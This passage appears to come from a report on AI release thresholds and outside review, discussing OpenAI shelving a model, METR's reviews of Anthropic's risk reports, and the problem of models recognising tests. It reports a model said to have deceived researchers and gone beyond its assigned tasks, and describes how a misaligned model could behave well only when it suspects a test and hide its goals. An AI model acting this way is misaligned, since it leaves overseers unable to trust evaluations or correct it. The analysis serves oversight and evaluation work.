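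A company's own standard can still stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that in late September the company confirmed it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

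OpenAI gave up something valuable, since people expected the model to be much better at working without human help. That makes its verdict fairly convincing, like DeepMind's verdict on its own sparse autoencoders. But outsiders couldn't tell from OpenAI's explanation what the threshold was or how narrowly earlier models had passed it.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version of Anthropic's numerical threshold in the policy that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic crosses the threshold when it sees or expects its models' capabilities improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, provided that the speedup is plausibly due to AI and not to extra computing power or other inputs.

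People disagreed about this threshold as soon as the estimated speedup came close to two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR, the testing organisation, used one of the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

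METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

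Part of the difficulty is choosing a baseline. METR found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous 12 months, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. The acceleration under the policy is greater than METR measured if AI was already speeding up research in 2025, and smaller if progress had been faster at some earlier time. Someone also has to decide how much of the speedup is due to AI.

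METR calls this an early warning threshold, which is a good reason to resolve doubts against the developer. If the estimate of 1.97 could be wrong by 0.2 in either direction, the real figure is almost as likely to be above two as below it. Requiring the developer to show that the figure is safely below two would already have triggered the warning, whereas requiring proof of a breach would let the developer wait.

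A developer can also change what it measures, sometimes for good reasons. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) objected that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully. The threshold in the July policy covers that kind of speedup. But a developer that can fix a flawed threshold can also rewrite one to avoid triggering it. It could guard against this by publishing the old wording beside the new and applying the old threshold to every model it had already begun to test.

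### Reviewers who need the developer's permission

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, starting with a pilot report on sabotage (METR, 2025). It examined individual claims most closely in its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026). METR agreed overall that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions. But it was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests.

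METR also thought Anthropic had made too few falsifiable predictions about the long tasks Opus 4.6 could perform. Anthropic had not said, even roughly, how much misbehaviour would be incompatible with its view that the model had no dangerous goals. METR classed this omission as minor, meaning it was very unlikely to change the report's conclusion. The omission is a much bigger problem for anyone who wants a stopping condition, because Anthropic could describe almost any amount of misbehaviour as compatible with its view.

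Anthropic listed some claims that would have to remain true for its assessment to cover later models. METR wanted to add the claim that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards. Such use might give the model more opportunity for sabotage than it had at Anthropic, and would substantially weaken one of the report's arguments. This is a good defeater because Anthropic could check for it in its own customer records.

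In May, METR was more critical of the February report's section on automated research. It thought the evidence, which included a small survey of employees, did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because its own tests and the absence of public reports since the model's release suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields. In March it had similarly drawn some confidence from weeks of public use without a major incident. Relying on such evidence is sensible for judging the risk today, but it can't have justified the release, and a few uneventful weeks are much weaker evidence than the Nimrod's 30 years.

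METR has worked under very different conditions. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement and did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any of its thresholds. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used far more private information.

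| Review | METR's access | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Included 10 working days of testing the model | Could review and edit it, though METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
| Speed of AI research, November 2026 | The private risk report and extensive other private data | Could redact private information, and METR could disclose that it had |

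Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out what the company expects of evaluators, including that they hold no equity in it. In October, Anthropic started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team can see much more as a result, but more of what it sees is secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, so the public can learn that a reviewer disagrees with Anthropic but often can't check why.

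METR can publish its disagreement, but Anthropic decides what to do about it. In medicine, a data monitoring committee at least has a recognised role in recommending that a trial stop. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of the company's risk report but had not done so for the August one.

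Reviewers also depend on what employees will tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. He said talking to METR was his job.

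Outsiders don't have enough information to decide who is right. But the researchers also feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly, and that could happen whichever account is true. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions for its March review of the company's report, and employees who are unsure what they may say will give shorter answers to such questions.

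Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A law could make such review compulsory. Whether this changed who controls the threshold would depend on what the auditors examined. If they only checked that a company had followed its own policy, a company with a lenient policy would pass.

### Tests that a model recognises

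Many of these thresholds depend on how a model behaves in tests. A model may detect some of these tests, and if it is misaligned, it could behave well in those and badly elsewhere.

Suppose a flawed model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it believes all 50 of a developer's test scenarios are real, the developer has a more than 99% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. If it suspects 96% of them, the chance falls to about 18%. The criterion is still "no misbehaviour in 50 scenarios", but it is now a much less severe test. The developer would need about 1,300 scenarios to regain the original chance of seeing misbehaviour.

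This is close to the worst case. A model that considers whether it is in a test may not conclude that it is, and even if it does, it may not behave differently. But a developer who relies on a pass needs evidence that the model's suspicion didn't change its behaviour. Anthropic argued in its report on Opus 4.6 that generating fresh scenarios for each run largely dealt with such risks. METR disagreed because it expected models to recognise that these scenarios were artificial too. It considered the tests weaker evidence against hidden goals without a detailed analysis of how suspicion affected the model's behaviour.

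A safety case can include a second indicator that tracks whether the test itself is valid, as Ratiu and colleagues suggest for cars. For instance, the developer could agree to treat a good result as inconclusive if the model shows signs of suspecting a test in more than 10% of scenarios. The developer can't look for these signs only in what the model writes, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, using a tool that describes activations, found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a test without mentioning it. The developer also can't fix the problem by training the model to stop mentioning tests, because that would lower the measured rate of suspicion while making the problem worse.

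A bad result needs less protection than a good one against the model suspecting a test, because suspicion usually gives a model a reason to behave better. The developer might still object that the model knew the scenario was artificial and was only playing along. That objection should count only if the developer said before the test that it would, and explained how anyone could tell whether it was true.
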